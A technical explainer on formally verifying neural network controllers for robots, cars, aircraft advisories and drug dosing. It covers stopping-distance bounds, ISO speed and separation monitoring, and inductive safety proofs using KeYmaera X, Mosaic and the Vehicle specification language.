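A person walking towards the robot uses up part of the distance while the robot stops. In the worst case the robot needs ε seconds to react and another (v + Aε)/b to stop, and an obstacle with a top speed of V approaches in a straight line all that time. The bound therefore grows by:

> V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)

The original robot takes 0.7 s to stop from 0.5 m/s. If people around it walk at up to 1 m/s, it needs another 0.7 m, or 0.935 m in total. Three quarters of this distance comes from the person's movement. Better brakes shorten both the robot's path and the time in which the person approaches.

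A corridor robot with A = b = 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 s can travel at up to 1.48 m/s when the nearest stationary obstacle is 1.25 m away. If the obstacle can move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.77 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of space, the same obstacle motion lowers the limit from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. For faster obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues find cases in which the robot may not drive through the door at all. Their published list of minimum distances for moving obstacles repeats the list for stationary obstacles, so it is safer to calculate these distances from the formula. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, the list gives 0.61 m, while the formula gives 1.70 m.

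The guarantee is also weaker than for walls. No rule can stop a person from walking into a robot that stands still, so the theorem establishes only that no collision happens while the robot is moving. The robotics literature calls this passive safety. A robot can satisfy it and still stop right in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake. To prevent that, Mitsch and colleagues add the distance the other party needs to react and stop:

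> V²/(2bₒ) + τV

Here τ is the other party's reaction time and bₒ their deceleration. Someone who walks at 1 m/s, reacts in half a second and slows down at 2 m/s² needs 0.75 m to stop. The robot in the example would then have to start braking 1.685 m away, beyond the one-metre range of the TurtleBot's lidar.

The robot may also be unable to see behind itself. For this case, Mitsch and colleagues make the robot responsible only for obstacles in its field of view, but require that it be able to stop before leaving the area it could see when it chose its path. With a half-circle of vision and a stopping distance of 0.235 m, it must not drive a curve with a radius below about 7.5 cm. People approaching from behind are responsible for avoiding the robot, which is reasonable in a lane but doubtful in a hospital corridor.

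Each of these bounds assumes that obstacles move no faster than V, so a child running at 3 m/s breaks the assumption if V is 1 m/s. The verifier can't detect this because the precondition contains only a number computed from V. Mitsch and colleagues propose a monitor that runs on the robot and is generated from the proof with a method called ModelPlex. It checks each decision against the envelope, as a shield does, and also checks whether the observed motion still fits the model. If an obstacle moves faster than V, the robot switches to a safe action such as stopping. By then it may be too late to stop before contact, but the robot will be moving more slowly.

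### The distance between a robot arm and a person

Factory safety standards include a similar calculation. An industrial arm that shares its workspace with people can use speed and separation monitoring. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this method as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives the details. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on applying the method.

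In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robot applications and robot cells. Speed and separation monitoring is in clause 5.14.5, under collaborative applications, according to the contents pages in ISO (2025). The Robot Report, a trade publication, says the revised ISO 10218 incorporates the requirements that used to be separate in ISO/TS 15066. However, ISO (2016) still lists the older specification as current. An engineer starting a project now should work from the 2025 text.

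The specification calls the minimum distance the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as a sum of six terms:

> Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* expresses the first three terms using speeds and times. The person moves throughout the reaction and stopping time. The arm moves at its current speed until it reacts, and at half that speed on average while it brakes.

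Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The sensors and control system take 0.1 s to react, and the arm takes 0.4 s to stop. These values and the margins in the table are illustrative and don't come from the standard.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | movement of the person until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
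| Sr | movement of the arm before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Ss | movement of the arm while it brakes | 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 | 0.20 |
| C | margin for how far the person can reach | assumed | 0.20 |
| Zd | error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.05 |
| Zr | error in the arm's position | about 0.1 mm | 0.00 |
| Sp | protective separation distance | sum | 1.35 |

Most of these terms have a counterpart in the wheeled robot's formula. Sh corresponds to the term with V. Sr and Ss correspond to the robot's own stopping distance, and Zd corresponds to the sensor error. C is added because a person can stretch out an arm faster than they can walk.

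The simplified calculation has no term for A because it assumes that the arm keeps its current speed until it reacts. This assumption is enough for a monitor that caps the arm's speed, but not for a precondition, because the network can accelerate the arm outside the box. If the arm can accelerate at 1 m/s², it may reach 1.1 m/s before the next decision. Including this acceleration, as Mitsch and colleagues do, raises the distance from 1.35 to 1.47 m.

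### Writing the arm's constraint

Stopping from 1.0 m/s in 0.4 s requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². For a controller that commands the arm's acceleration along the line to the person, the constraint is:

> distance to the person in [0, 1.47], speed towards the person in [0, 1.0], all other inputs in their working ranges ⇒ commanded acceleration towards the person ≤ −2.5

This constraint combines the standard's sum with the wheeled robot's formula and is not taken from a verified arm controller. The deceleration of 2.5 should be less than the drives can achieve, so that the network has the same kind of tolerance as before. Speed bands help here too. If the arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.93 m instead of 1.47 m. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, a study of the same kind of workplace, reports that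 factories typically set a constant speed to suit the most restrictive situation possible, which makes each task take longer. This is the industrial equivalent of using one box for everything.

An arm is harder to fit into this form than a wheeled robot. An arm's controller usually receives joint angles and joint speeds, and the speed towards a person depends on both, as well as on the arm's geometry. A box over joint readings can't express that one part of the arm is approaching someone at up to 1.0 m/s. The practical solution is to calculate the distance and approach speed in ordinary software and pass them to the network as inputs. The proof about the network then depends on that software, which needs its own checks.

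*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains that the distance calculation applies in general to every pair of moving parts, such as the gripper and a hand or the arm's elbow and a head, although the study itself treats the person as a single rigid body. Six moving parts on the arm and four on the person would give 24 pairs, and four speed bands would then require 96 boxes, one for each pair in each band. Treating the person as one body and the arm as one envelope around all its parts reduces the number of boxes but makes the robot stop more often.

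An engineer can cite ISO 10218-2 in support of these numbers only for uses and hazards within its scope. The standard excludes consumer products, medical uses, service robots that the public can access, and the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile platform. The builder of a household robot could use the same arithmetic but couldn't claim that the standard covers the robot.

In many installations, the speed limit doesn't depend on a trained controller. Marvel and Norcross describe speed and separation monitoring as the job of external observer systems built into the robot's workcell. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the neural networks locate the people, and the system sets the arm to the highest speed allowed at their distance from it. The speed rule is easy to check in such a system. The difficult part is Zd, which has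 to cover the largest error the networks make in locating someone. If the networks miss a person entirely, the system has no distance to compare with the limit, and a larger Zd doesn't help.

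## Adaptive cruise control: when a one-step constraint keeps a car safe indefinitely

Stopping distance can be used to set sound bounds for a constraint, but the verifier still checks only one observation at a time. The main objection to open-loop verification is that a network can satisfy every constraint and still cause a crash, because the constraints do not cover how its actions change later observations.

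Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and its controller decides every 0.1 seconds. Its only constraint is to brake fully when the car in front is within 20 metres. The gap is now 21 metres and shrinking at 15 m/s. The constraint doesn't apply yet, so the controller is free to hold its speed, and does. At the next decision the gap is 19.5 metres, and the controller brakes fully. But the car needs 22.5 metres to stop closing in, so it hits the car in front at about 5.5 m/s, even though both decisions satisfied the constraint.

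An engineer needs an argument that the constraints together are enough to ensure safety, because a longer list doesn't guarantee it. For example, the aircraft networks for which Bak and Tran found collisions pass most of the ACAS Xu checks.

### Three hand-written constraints for a learned cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows down behind other cars. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained networks to imitate a production version of this function and checked them with NeVer2, their own training and verification tool. Each network receives the car's own speed (0 to 50 m/s), the relative speed of the car in front (−50 to 50 m/s) and the gap D (0 to 150 metres). It outputs an acceleration a in m/s². The published results use a minimum time gap of 1.5 seconds and an extra margin of 5 metres.

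The team chose three properties, where vᵣ is the relative speed and ε is a tolerance in metres:

- OutBounds: for all inputs in range, −3 ≤ a ≤ 1
- Near0: if 1.5vᵣ + 5 ≥ D + ε, the car must not accelerate (−3 ≤ a ≤ 0)
- Far0: if 1.5vᵣ + 5 ≤ D − ε, the car must not brake (0 ≤ a ≤ 1)

| Property | ε = 0 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OutBounds | proved for all three networks | proved for all three |
| Near0 | failed for all three | proved for one |
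| Far0 | failed for all three | proved for one |

Every check took less than a minute, on networks with 30 to 90 ReLUs. The failures at ε = 0 are not surprising, because Near0 and Far0 then share a boundary where a network can satisfy both only by outputting exactly zero, which a trained network will hardly ever do. A tolerance of 20 metres removes the conflict, but it leaves a band 40 metres wide in which the car may either accelerate or brake. It also means that Near0 never applies at relative speeds below 10 m/s, because 1.5 × 10 + 5 − 20 is zero.

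The formulas multiply the time gap by the relative speed, although the paper defines the minimum distance using the car's own speed. If two cars drive 10 metres apart at 30 m/s, the minimum distance based on the car's own speed is 50 metres with the margin, so the car is much too close. The formulas give a minimum of 5 metres because the relative speed is zero, so Far0 with ε = 0 applies and forbids braking. This may be a misprint, but if the tool checked the formulas as printed, some of the observations counted as failures may be ones where the network was right to brake.

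Near0 would not prevent a crash under either reading. Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, and count the relative speed as positive when the gap is shrinking. Near0 then applies from 35 metres, but the car needs 67 metres to stop at 3 m/s², the strongest braking the controller can command. Near0 also doesn't require braking, since zero acceleration satisfies it. A bound that grows only in proportion to speed will always be too short at high enough speeds.

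### Getting the constraint from a safety proof

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) answers the objection by deriving the constraint from a proof about the physics. The method is called VerSAILLE.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car is at a position p, which must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The control envelope allows any velocity for which p + Tv > 0. From a positive position, any allowed velocity keeps the position positive until the next decision. The positive positions are therefore an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves under allowed actions. The constraint on a network N is:

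> p > 0 ⇒ p + T·N(p) > 0

This covers only one decision, but that decision leads to another positive position, where the same constraint applies again.

A real car controls its acceleration, so the invariant also has to include speed. Let p be the gap to the car in front, v the speed at which the gap is closing, a the acceleration and B the full braking deceleration. (Teuber and colleagues use different signs.) The front car drives at a constant speed, so any change in the following car's speed changes v by the same amount. The invariant is that the gap is positive and larger than the braking distance:

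> p > 0 and p > v²/(2B)

The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration if the gap will still exceed the braking distance after T seconds:

> p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

The full formula has one more condition, for a car that stops closing in on the car ahead partway through the interval. The gap could reach zero and open again before the next decision, so checking only at the end of the interval would miss the collision.

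If B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 seconds, and a 25-metre gap is closing at 15 m/s, holding speed for one step leaves 23.5 metres. That is more than the 22.5-metre braking distance, so the envelope allows it. Accelerating at 5 m/s² would also leave about 23.5 metres but would increase the braking distance to 24, so the envelope forbids it. At the next decision, with the gap at 23.5 metres, the car may no longer hold its speed, because that would leave only 22 metres. The car in the opening example had a gap of 21 metres, so it was already outside the invariant. The controller's error came earlier, at an observation the 20-metre constraint did not cover.

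To prove the envelope safe, Teuber and colleagues use differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine software with continuous motion. A program in this logic can set a variable, pick any value that passes a test, follow a differential equation for a while, or repeat a series of steps any number of times. A formula can express that a condition holds after every possible run of the program. For cruise control, the program repeatedly picks any acceleration the envelope allows, then lets the cars move for at most T seconds. Using KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for ground robots, the team proved that if the car starts inside the invariant, the gap is positive after any number of repetitions. The proof again covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

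ModelPlex, which can also generate a runtime monitor, turns the envelope into a formula about the observation and the chosen action. VerSAILLE combines this formula with the invariant and gives the verifier one input-output constraint:

> state in the invariant ⇒ action allowed by the envelope

### Why one step is enough

The car starts inside the invariant. If the verifier has proved the constraint, the network's action there is one the envelope allows. The proof about the physics shows that every allowed action keeps the car inside the invariant until the next decision. By induction, the car never leaves the invariant, where the gap is always positive. The experiments limit the time between decisions to 0.1 seconds, but the guarantee covers a trip of any length.

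To formalize this argument, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in the logic that computes exactly the same outputs. They then show that every behavior of this program is also a possible behavior of the envelope, so the safety theorem also holds for the network. The theory covers most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, but their software handles only ReLU networks.

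The objection is therefore correct for an arbitrary list of constraints, including the three from Genoa, but not for a constraint of this form. Its precondition covers every state the car can reach, and its postcondition guarantees that the next state satisfies the precondition again. The verifier doesn't need a model of the car, because the proof in KeYmaera X already accounts for the car's motion. Someone still has to find a suitable envelope and invariant, which is the hard part for a new kind of robot.

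### Squared speed and the Mosaic method

The invariant contains v² because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The envelope also squares a sum that includes the network's output, and it joins several cases with "or". Most verifiers in 2024 accepted only linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement, so they could not handle such a formula, though some, such as α,β-CROWN, now can. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, which splits the formula into queries that a linear verifier can handle.

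Mosaic first adds linear approximations of each nonlinear condition. The experiments use B = 100, which makes the condition p ≥ v²/200. This holds for closing speeds up to 50 whenever p is at least 12.5, and for speeds between 50 and 100 whenever p is at least 50. The stopping-distance constraints use the same speed bands in another form. Mosaic also keeps the exact condition so that it can correct the approximation later.

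Mosaic then cuts the input space into non-overlapping pieces. Each piece has its own list of unsafe outputs, so the verifier explores each piece only once, however long the list is. The cruise control formula becomes 20 queries. The largest aircraft formula could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions if expanded naively, and Mosaic reduces them to about 19,000 queries.

The linear verifier, nnenum, searches each piece for counterexamples. Some of these are false alarms that violate only the approximation, not the original formula. To filter them out, Mosaic takes the region around each counterexample in which the same ReLUs stay active. The network is linear in that region, so a solver for polynomial arithmetic can check it against the original formula. The number of variables in this check depends on the inputs, not on the size of the network. For one cruise control network,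 the filter discarded 1,889 false alarms.

In principle, the combined method is sound and complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise linear networks. It can also list every region where the network breaks the constraint, which is useful for retraining.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

The team trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLUs and another with four such layers. Their tool, N³V, took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs. In one simulated run, it made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and the car crashed, although full braking would have needed a gap of only about 3.

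The team retrained this network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe except when the gap was 0.08 or less and the relative speed was low. An emergency-braking backup has to take over in those cases, so the guarantee for unlimited time applies to the network and the backup together.

The second study concerned networks for vertical collision avoidance. Each has 270 ReLUs and outputs one of nine advisories for the pilot, such as to climb or descend. The system selects the network based on the previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope and an invariant for this problem, so Teuber and colleagues reused them. The table gives the results for intruders in level flight.

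| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
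| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the network switches the advice from climb to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that better advice could have avoided. The number of regions doesn't measure the risk. The two safe results leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and even those two networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

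The third study used a simulated Zeppelin that had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the controller flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with a confirmed counterexample. Only particular sequences of gusts made the controller's actions dangerous, and these were rare in the simulator, which drew each gust at random. The 30,000 steps were therefore weak evidence that the controller could handle such sequences safely.

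### The comparison with closed-loop tools

At each time step, closed-loop tools enclose the set of possible states in a slightly larger set that is easier to calculate with, so the errors build up. Teuber and colleagues ran four such tools on the larger cruise control network, covering only 0.009% of the states that N³V covered.

| Tool | Share of states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 seconds | 711 seconds |
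| JuliaReach, CORA, POLAR | 0.009% | no answer | – |
| N³V, on the retrained network | 100% | safe for unlimited time | 124 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favours N³V. Its 124 seconds don't include the human work of finding and proving the envelope, although an engineer does this only once per physical model. The team also chose the settings for the competing methods, trying between four and twelve configurations of each. Still, the gap is too wide for better settings to explain all of it, and tuning can't extend a proof about a fixed number of seconds to trips of any length.

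The team also tried to use NNV to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the curved boundary, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV also "verified" the original network, which was known to cause crashes.

### What the proof assumes

The cruise control proof assumes that the front car never changes speed. If two cars drive at 30 m/s with one metre between them, their closing speed is zero, so they are inside the invariant. If the front car then brakes at 5 m/s² and the second car brakes equally hard 0.1 seconds later, the second car needs a gap of 3 metres to avoid a collision, but has only one. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², with the same delay, it needs 25.5 metres. The proof is correct for the model, but no one should use this model to certify a car.

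The network must also receive the true gap and closing speed. This proof doesn't allow for sensor error, although a proof can do so if the error is bounded. The physical model must be right too, including its assumption that an acceleration command takes effect immediately. The experiments set full braking to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if distances are in metres. The envelope's proof holds for any braking strength, so an engineer could use a realistic value, but would then have to train and check a new network.

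The guarantee is also limited to the ranges N³V checked, which were gaps up to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The theorem as formally stated doesn't cover runs that leave these ranges, such as one in which the gap grows beyond 100 and the car later catches up.

### Varying speeds, automatic envelopes and drug doses

Prebet and colleagues removed the assumption of constant speed for a car on a single highway lane. The front car may brake or accelerate at any moment within its physical limits, and the following car's reaction time and braking strength may vary within known bounds. When the car is behind another, its envelope requires that at least a car's length would remain between their reference positions if both braked to a stop, with the front car braking as hard as possible and the following car braking only at its guaranteed minimum. The two cars from the last example, one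 metre apart at 30 m/s, would violate this invariant.

The researchers wanted to check networks trained in a public driving simulator, but its "brake" action didn't match its written specification. The action lowers a target speed by one step, and the car then moves towards the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would "brake" by lowering its target to 15 m/s and speeding up, so no proof about the written specification could apply to it. The researchers changed the setting so that the network controlled braking directly and trained a new network, but verification found it unsafe. They report 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment that braking could have avoided. The check also required the assumption that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it.

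An engineer may also be able to compute the envelope instead of designing it by hand. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) constructs envelopes from robust control invariant sets, which are sets of states that a suitable controller can always keep the system inside. The paper proves that these envelopes automatically satisfy the safety statement in differential dynamic logic for all time. This could help most with robots that have no published envelope.

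Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied the same reasoning to a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours. If c is the current concentration in the blood and k is the peak rise caused by one unit of the drug, the constraint is:

> c ≤ limit ⇒ c + k × dose ≤ limit

Once the patient's parameters are fixed, k is a constant, so the constraint is linear and the verifier Marabou can check it directly. The exponential curves for absorption and elimination appear only in a separate proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. That proof uses induction over the doses and requires the concentration from each dose to peak before the next dose is given. After that, the concentration from earlier doses can only decline, so the concentration at the time of each decision is an upper limit on what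 they contribute later.

The constraint prevents only overdoses, so a network that gives almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on synthetic data and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The published theorem also adds up only the doses the controller gives. Any drug already in the patient's blood counts towards the first decision but is missing from the total afterwards, so the theorem fully covers only patients who start with none. Finally, Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without a proof it could check, so a bug in Marabou would invalidate the result.

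## A car in a cross-wind: units, sensor error and the proof about the road

The cruise control proof needed a logic for continuous motion. For a model that moves in discrete steps and uses only addition, ordinary algebra is enough to find the constraint and prove that it works. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives such an example, in which a neural network steers a car along a straight road in a gusty side wind. The example adapts a 1990 problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, in which the controller was written by hand.

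The road is 6 units wide with 0 at its centre, so the car is on the road when its position is between −3 and 3. The requirement is that it stays there as long as the wind speed shifts by no more than 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by no more than 0.25.

### What happens in one time step

Each step of the model has four parts:

- the wind speed shifts by at most 1
- the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the new wind speed
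- the sensor reports the new position, with an error of at most 0.25
- the network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in velocity

The network receives neither the wind speed nor the car's velocity. The wind speed has no limit. After a hundred shifts of 1 in the same direction, it is 100, and the car needs a velocity of about −100 to stay in place. Three such shifts move a car that doesn't steer to position 1, then 3, then 6. A tutorial from Imandra, the maker of a theorem prover, uses the hand-written version of the problem. Given a faulty controller, the prover finds that three shifts of 1 push the car more than 3 units off course.

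The constraint on the network is:

> |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |output + 2x − y| < 1.25

The car has just moved from y to x, so if it keeps moving at the same rate, its next position will be x + (x − y), or 2x − y. The network's output shifts this forecast, and the constraint requires the result to lie within 1.25 of the centre.

### Where 3.25 and 1.25 come from

A car on the road is at most 3 units from the centre, and sensor error can add up to 0.25 to the reading. The limit of 3.25 therefore covers every reading the network can receive while the car is on the road.

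The second number takes a little more work. Let p be the car's true position and q its true position one step earlier. The car moved by its velocity plus the wind speed, so these two add up to p − q. The network then changes the velocity by its output, and the wind shifts again, which gives:

> next position = output + 2p − q + wind shift

The network has only the readings x and y. Using x in place of p introduces an error of up to 0.25, which counts twice because the formula doubles p. Using y in place of q adds up to another 0.25. The sensor can therefore put the forecast off by 0.75 and the wind by 1, a total of 1.75. This leaves 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 for the network, or in general:

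> tolerance = half the road's width − largest wind shift − 3 × largest sensor error

A better sensor, with an error of at most 0.1, would raise the tolerance to 1.7. A sensor error of two thirds of a unit would reduce the tolerance to zero, and then no network could satisfy the constraint.

The model treats the car as a point. If the units are metres and the car is 1.8 metres wide, its centre has to stay within 2.1 metres of the middle of the road. The tolerance then falls to 0.35 and the limit on the readings to 2.35.

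### The induction over time steps

As in the cruise control proof, a one-step constraint is enough if an invariant connects one step to the next. An invariant that works here has three parts:

- the position is within 3 of the centre
- the latest reading is within 0.25 of the position
- position + velocity + wind speed is within 2 of the centre

The sum in the last part is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't shift. The invariant holds at the start because all the car's values are zero.

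Suppose it holds at some step. The wind speed changes by at most 1, so the next position is within 2 + 1 = 3 of the centre. The new reading is within 0.25 of that position, so both readings are within 3.25 of zero and the constraint applies. It keeps output + 2x − y within 1.25 of zero. The new sum of position, velocity and wind speed differs from that value only by the sensor errors, which total at most 0.75, so the sum is again within 2 of zero. All three parts hold after the step, and therefore after any number of steps. The wind speed and the velocity can each grow without limit, but they must nearly cancel.

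Daggitt and colleagues carried out their induction in Agda, a proof assistant like Rocq.

### The same constraint in the network's units

The network in this example doesn't receive x and y directly. Networks train best on inputs of a standard size, so the car's software first converts each reading from metres to (reading + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. The verifier checks the network alone, so its query has to use the converted numbers. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings, then x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, and the constraint changes as follows:

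| | In metres | In the network's units |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of each reading | −3.25 | 0.09375 |
| Upper limit of each reading | 3.25 | 0.90625 |
| Expression to bound | output + 2x − y | output + 16x₀ − 8x₁ |
| Allowed range | −1.25 to 1.25 | 2.75 to 5.25 |

A violation can lie on either side of the allowed range, so the verifier needs two queries, and the constraint holds only if both are UNSAT. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows both. In one, the verifier searches for inputs where 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, with y₀ as the output, an inequality that few engineers would recognise as a rule about staying on a road.

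Suppose someone forgets the conversion and gives the verifier the constraint in metres. The verifier then applies the limits −3.25 and 3.25 to the network's inputs, where they stand for readings from −30 to 22 metres. The readings the engineer had in mind make up only one sixty-fourth of this box. The postcondition is wrong too, because it now bounds output + 2x₀ − x₁.

This mistake can make the verifier reject a good controller. The controller with output = y − 2x always steers towards the centre, so it satisfies the correct constraint perfectly. When both readings are 3 metres, its output is −3 and both converted readings are 0.875. The wrongly written expression then equals −3 + 0.875 = −2.125, which the verifier counts as a violation.

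It can also make the verifier accept a bad controller. A controller with output = x₁ − 2x₀ satisfies the wrong constraint everywhere, because the constraint's expression is then always zero. The table shows where three cars with perfect sensors end up after three wind shifts of 1.

| Controller | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| output = y − 2x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
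| output = x₁ − 2x₀ | 1 | 2.25 | 3.56 |

The last car leaves the road at the third step, even though the verifier has "proved" its constraint. The same controller would also pass if the engineer converted the limits on the readings but forgot to convert the postcondition. Unlike a false counterexample, a false proof probably won't prompt anyone to check the specification.

The mistake is easy to make because the constraint also exists in a version without any conversion. An earlier paper (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022, *Vehicle*) and the specification in the Vehicle tutorial *Exporting to Agda* both give the verifier limits of −3.25 and 3.25, which are correct for a network that takes its readings in metres. Someone who applied the tutorial's file to a network trained on converted readings would run the wrong check, and the software would not report an error, because the specification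 language gives metres and converted readings the same type, a list of two numbers. Separate types would catch the mistake.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues split the argument for the car, and for any program that contains a neural network, into three lemmas:

1. Any controller that satisfies the constraint in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies the converted constraint also satisfies the constraint in metres, once the conversion is placed in front of it.
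3. The trained network satisfies the converted constraint.

The first lemma, the induction, doesn't mention neural networks, so it suits a proof assistant. The last suits a verifier. The middle lemma takes two lines of algebra for this car, but in general neither tool handles it well. Verifiers aren't built for the code that does the conversion, or for inputs that aren't continuous numbers. In a proof assistant, someone would have to write out the converted constraint by hand, and it can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

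Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no input, which the software converts to 1 or 0. A query can require the input to be 0 or 1, but each such input can double the number of cases, so ten of them can produce 1,024. The usual workaround is to allow any value from 0 to 1. An UNSAT answer is still valid, because the range includes both possible values. But a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't show a real violation, because the actual input can only be 0 or 1.

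### One specification for training, verification and proof

In the Vehicle language, the engineer can write the constraint once, in metres, along with the unit conversion. A compiler then translates the constraint for three kinds of tool.

For training, the compiler produces a loss function, which measures how badly a network breaks the constraint. The loss function replaces true and false with numbers. In one available scheme, true is 0, false is 1, and "a and b" becomes a + b − ab. If the two halves of an "and" condition score 0.2 and 0.5, the whole condition scores 0.6, and training tries to lower that score.

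For verification, the compiler solves for x and y in terms of the network's inputs and writes the two queries for Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so the engineer sees a position on the road instead of 0.875. Vehicle makes the queries easier to write but doesn't let Marabou check anything new. If a constraint contains a squared speed, like the one for cruise control, Vehicle produces an error message identifying the nonlinear part.

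The compiler exports the constraint to the proof assistant as a fact about a function whose inner workings are hidden, which makes large networks possible. The network in the 2022 paper has over 20,000 nodes, while earlier proofs in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that a network this size is "complete overkill" for the task, since the formula y − 2x would be enough.

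A proof assistant may recheck a file several times a minute, and running the verifier each time would take too long. Vehicle therefore stores the verifier's answer with a hash of the network file (a short code computed from its contents). If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof in Agda fails. This is useful because engineers retrain networks often, and a proof about an old version may not hold for the new one.

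### Four proof assistants and a drug pump

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, add exports for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra to the existing one for Agda, and prove the theorem about the road in all four. Each export takes fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, compared with about 64,000 for the links to training tools and verifiers.

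The main difficulty in the export is that "true or false" can mean two things in a proof assistant. The assistant can compute whether a given number is at most 0, but not whether a constraint holds for all readings, because it has no copy of the network. The compiler therefore has to export the first as a calculation and the second as a statement to prove, and it determines which form to use without the engineer's help.

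A choice of proof assistants is useful because their mathematical libraries differ. Agda's standard library does not include the real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers there, which is sound only for networks without functions such as tanh. Rocq has good libraries for calculus, which the team needed for its second case study, the antibiotic controller from the previous section.

In that controller's constraint, the peak from a new dose depends on exponentials. Their values may be irrational, so the specification uses decimal bounds slightly above and below them, and a separate proof in Rocq shows that the bounds are correct. The network has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The team trained it with Vehicle's loss function, which they didn't use for the car.

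The constraints in the exported file also differ from the specification in the main text. They require every dose to be greater than zero and, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, require only that the dose be below 0.001. If the concentration is exactly at the limit, any dose above zero takes the peak over it, so the exported constraints do not quite guarantee what the theorem assumes. With the published parameters, the excess is at most about 0.00004 on a limit of 30, which is medically irrelevant. Daggitt and colleagues say that they had to adapt the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, and that the version in the main text is sufficient for the theorem.

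### What the proof takes on trust

The proof assistant checks the induction but not the claim about the network. In Rocq and Imandra, the network's constraint is an axiom, a statement the system accepts without proof. In Isabelle/HOL it is an explicit assumption, which is more transparent because anyone who applies the theorem to a particular network can see what it depends on. Only Agda and Rocq have the stored answer and the hash, so Isabelle/HOL and Imandra can still accept a theorem after the network it describes has changed. According to Vehicle's manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, an export to Agda without the stored answer turns every constraint into a postulate, Agda's term for an axiom. A proof that uses the resulting file can look complete even though nobody has verified the network.

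As with the antibiotic controller, the result therefore depends on Marabou's answer being right. Imandra already has a verified program that checks Marabou's proofs, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect it to Vehicle.

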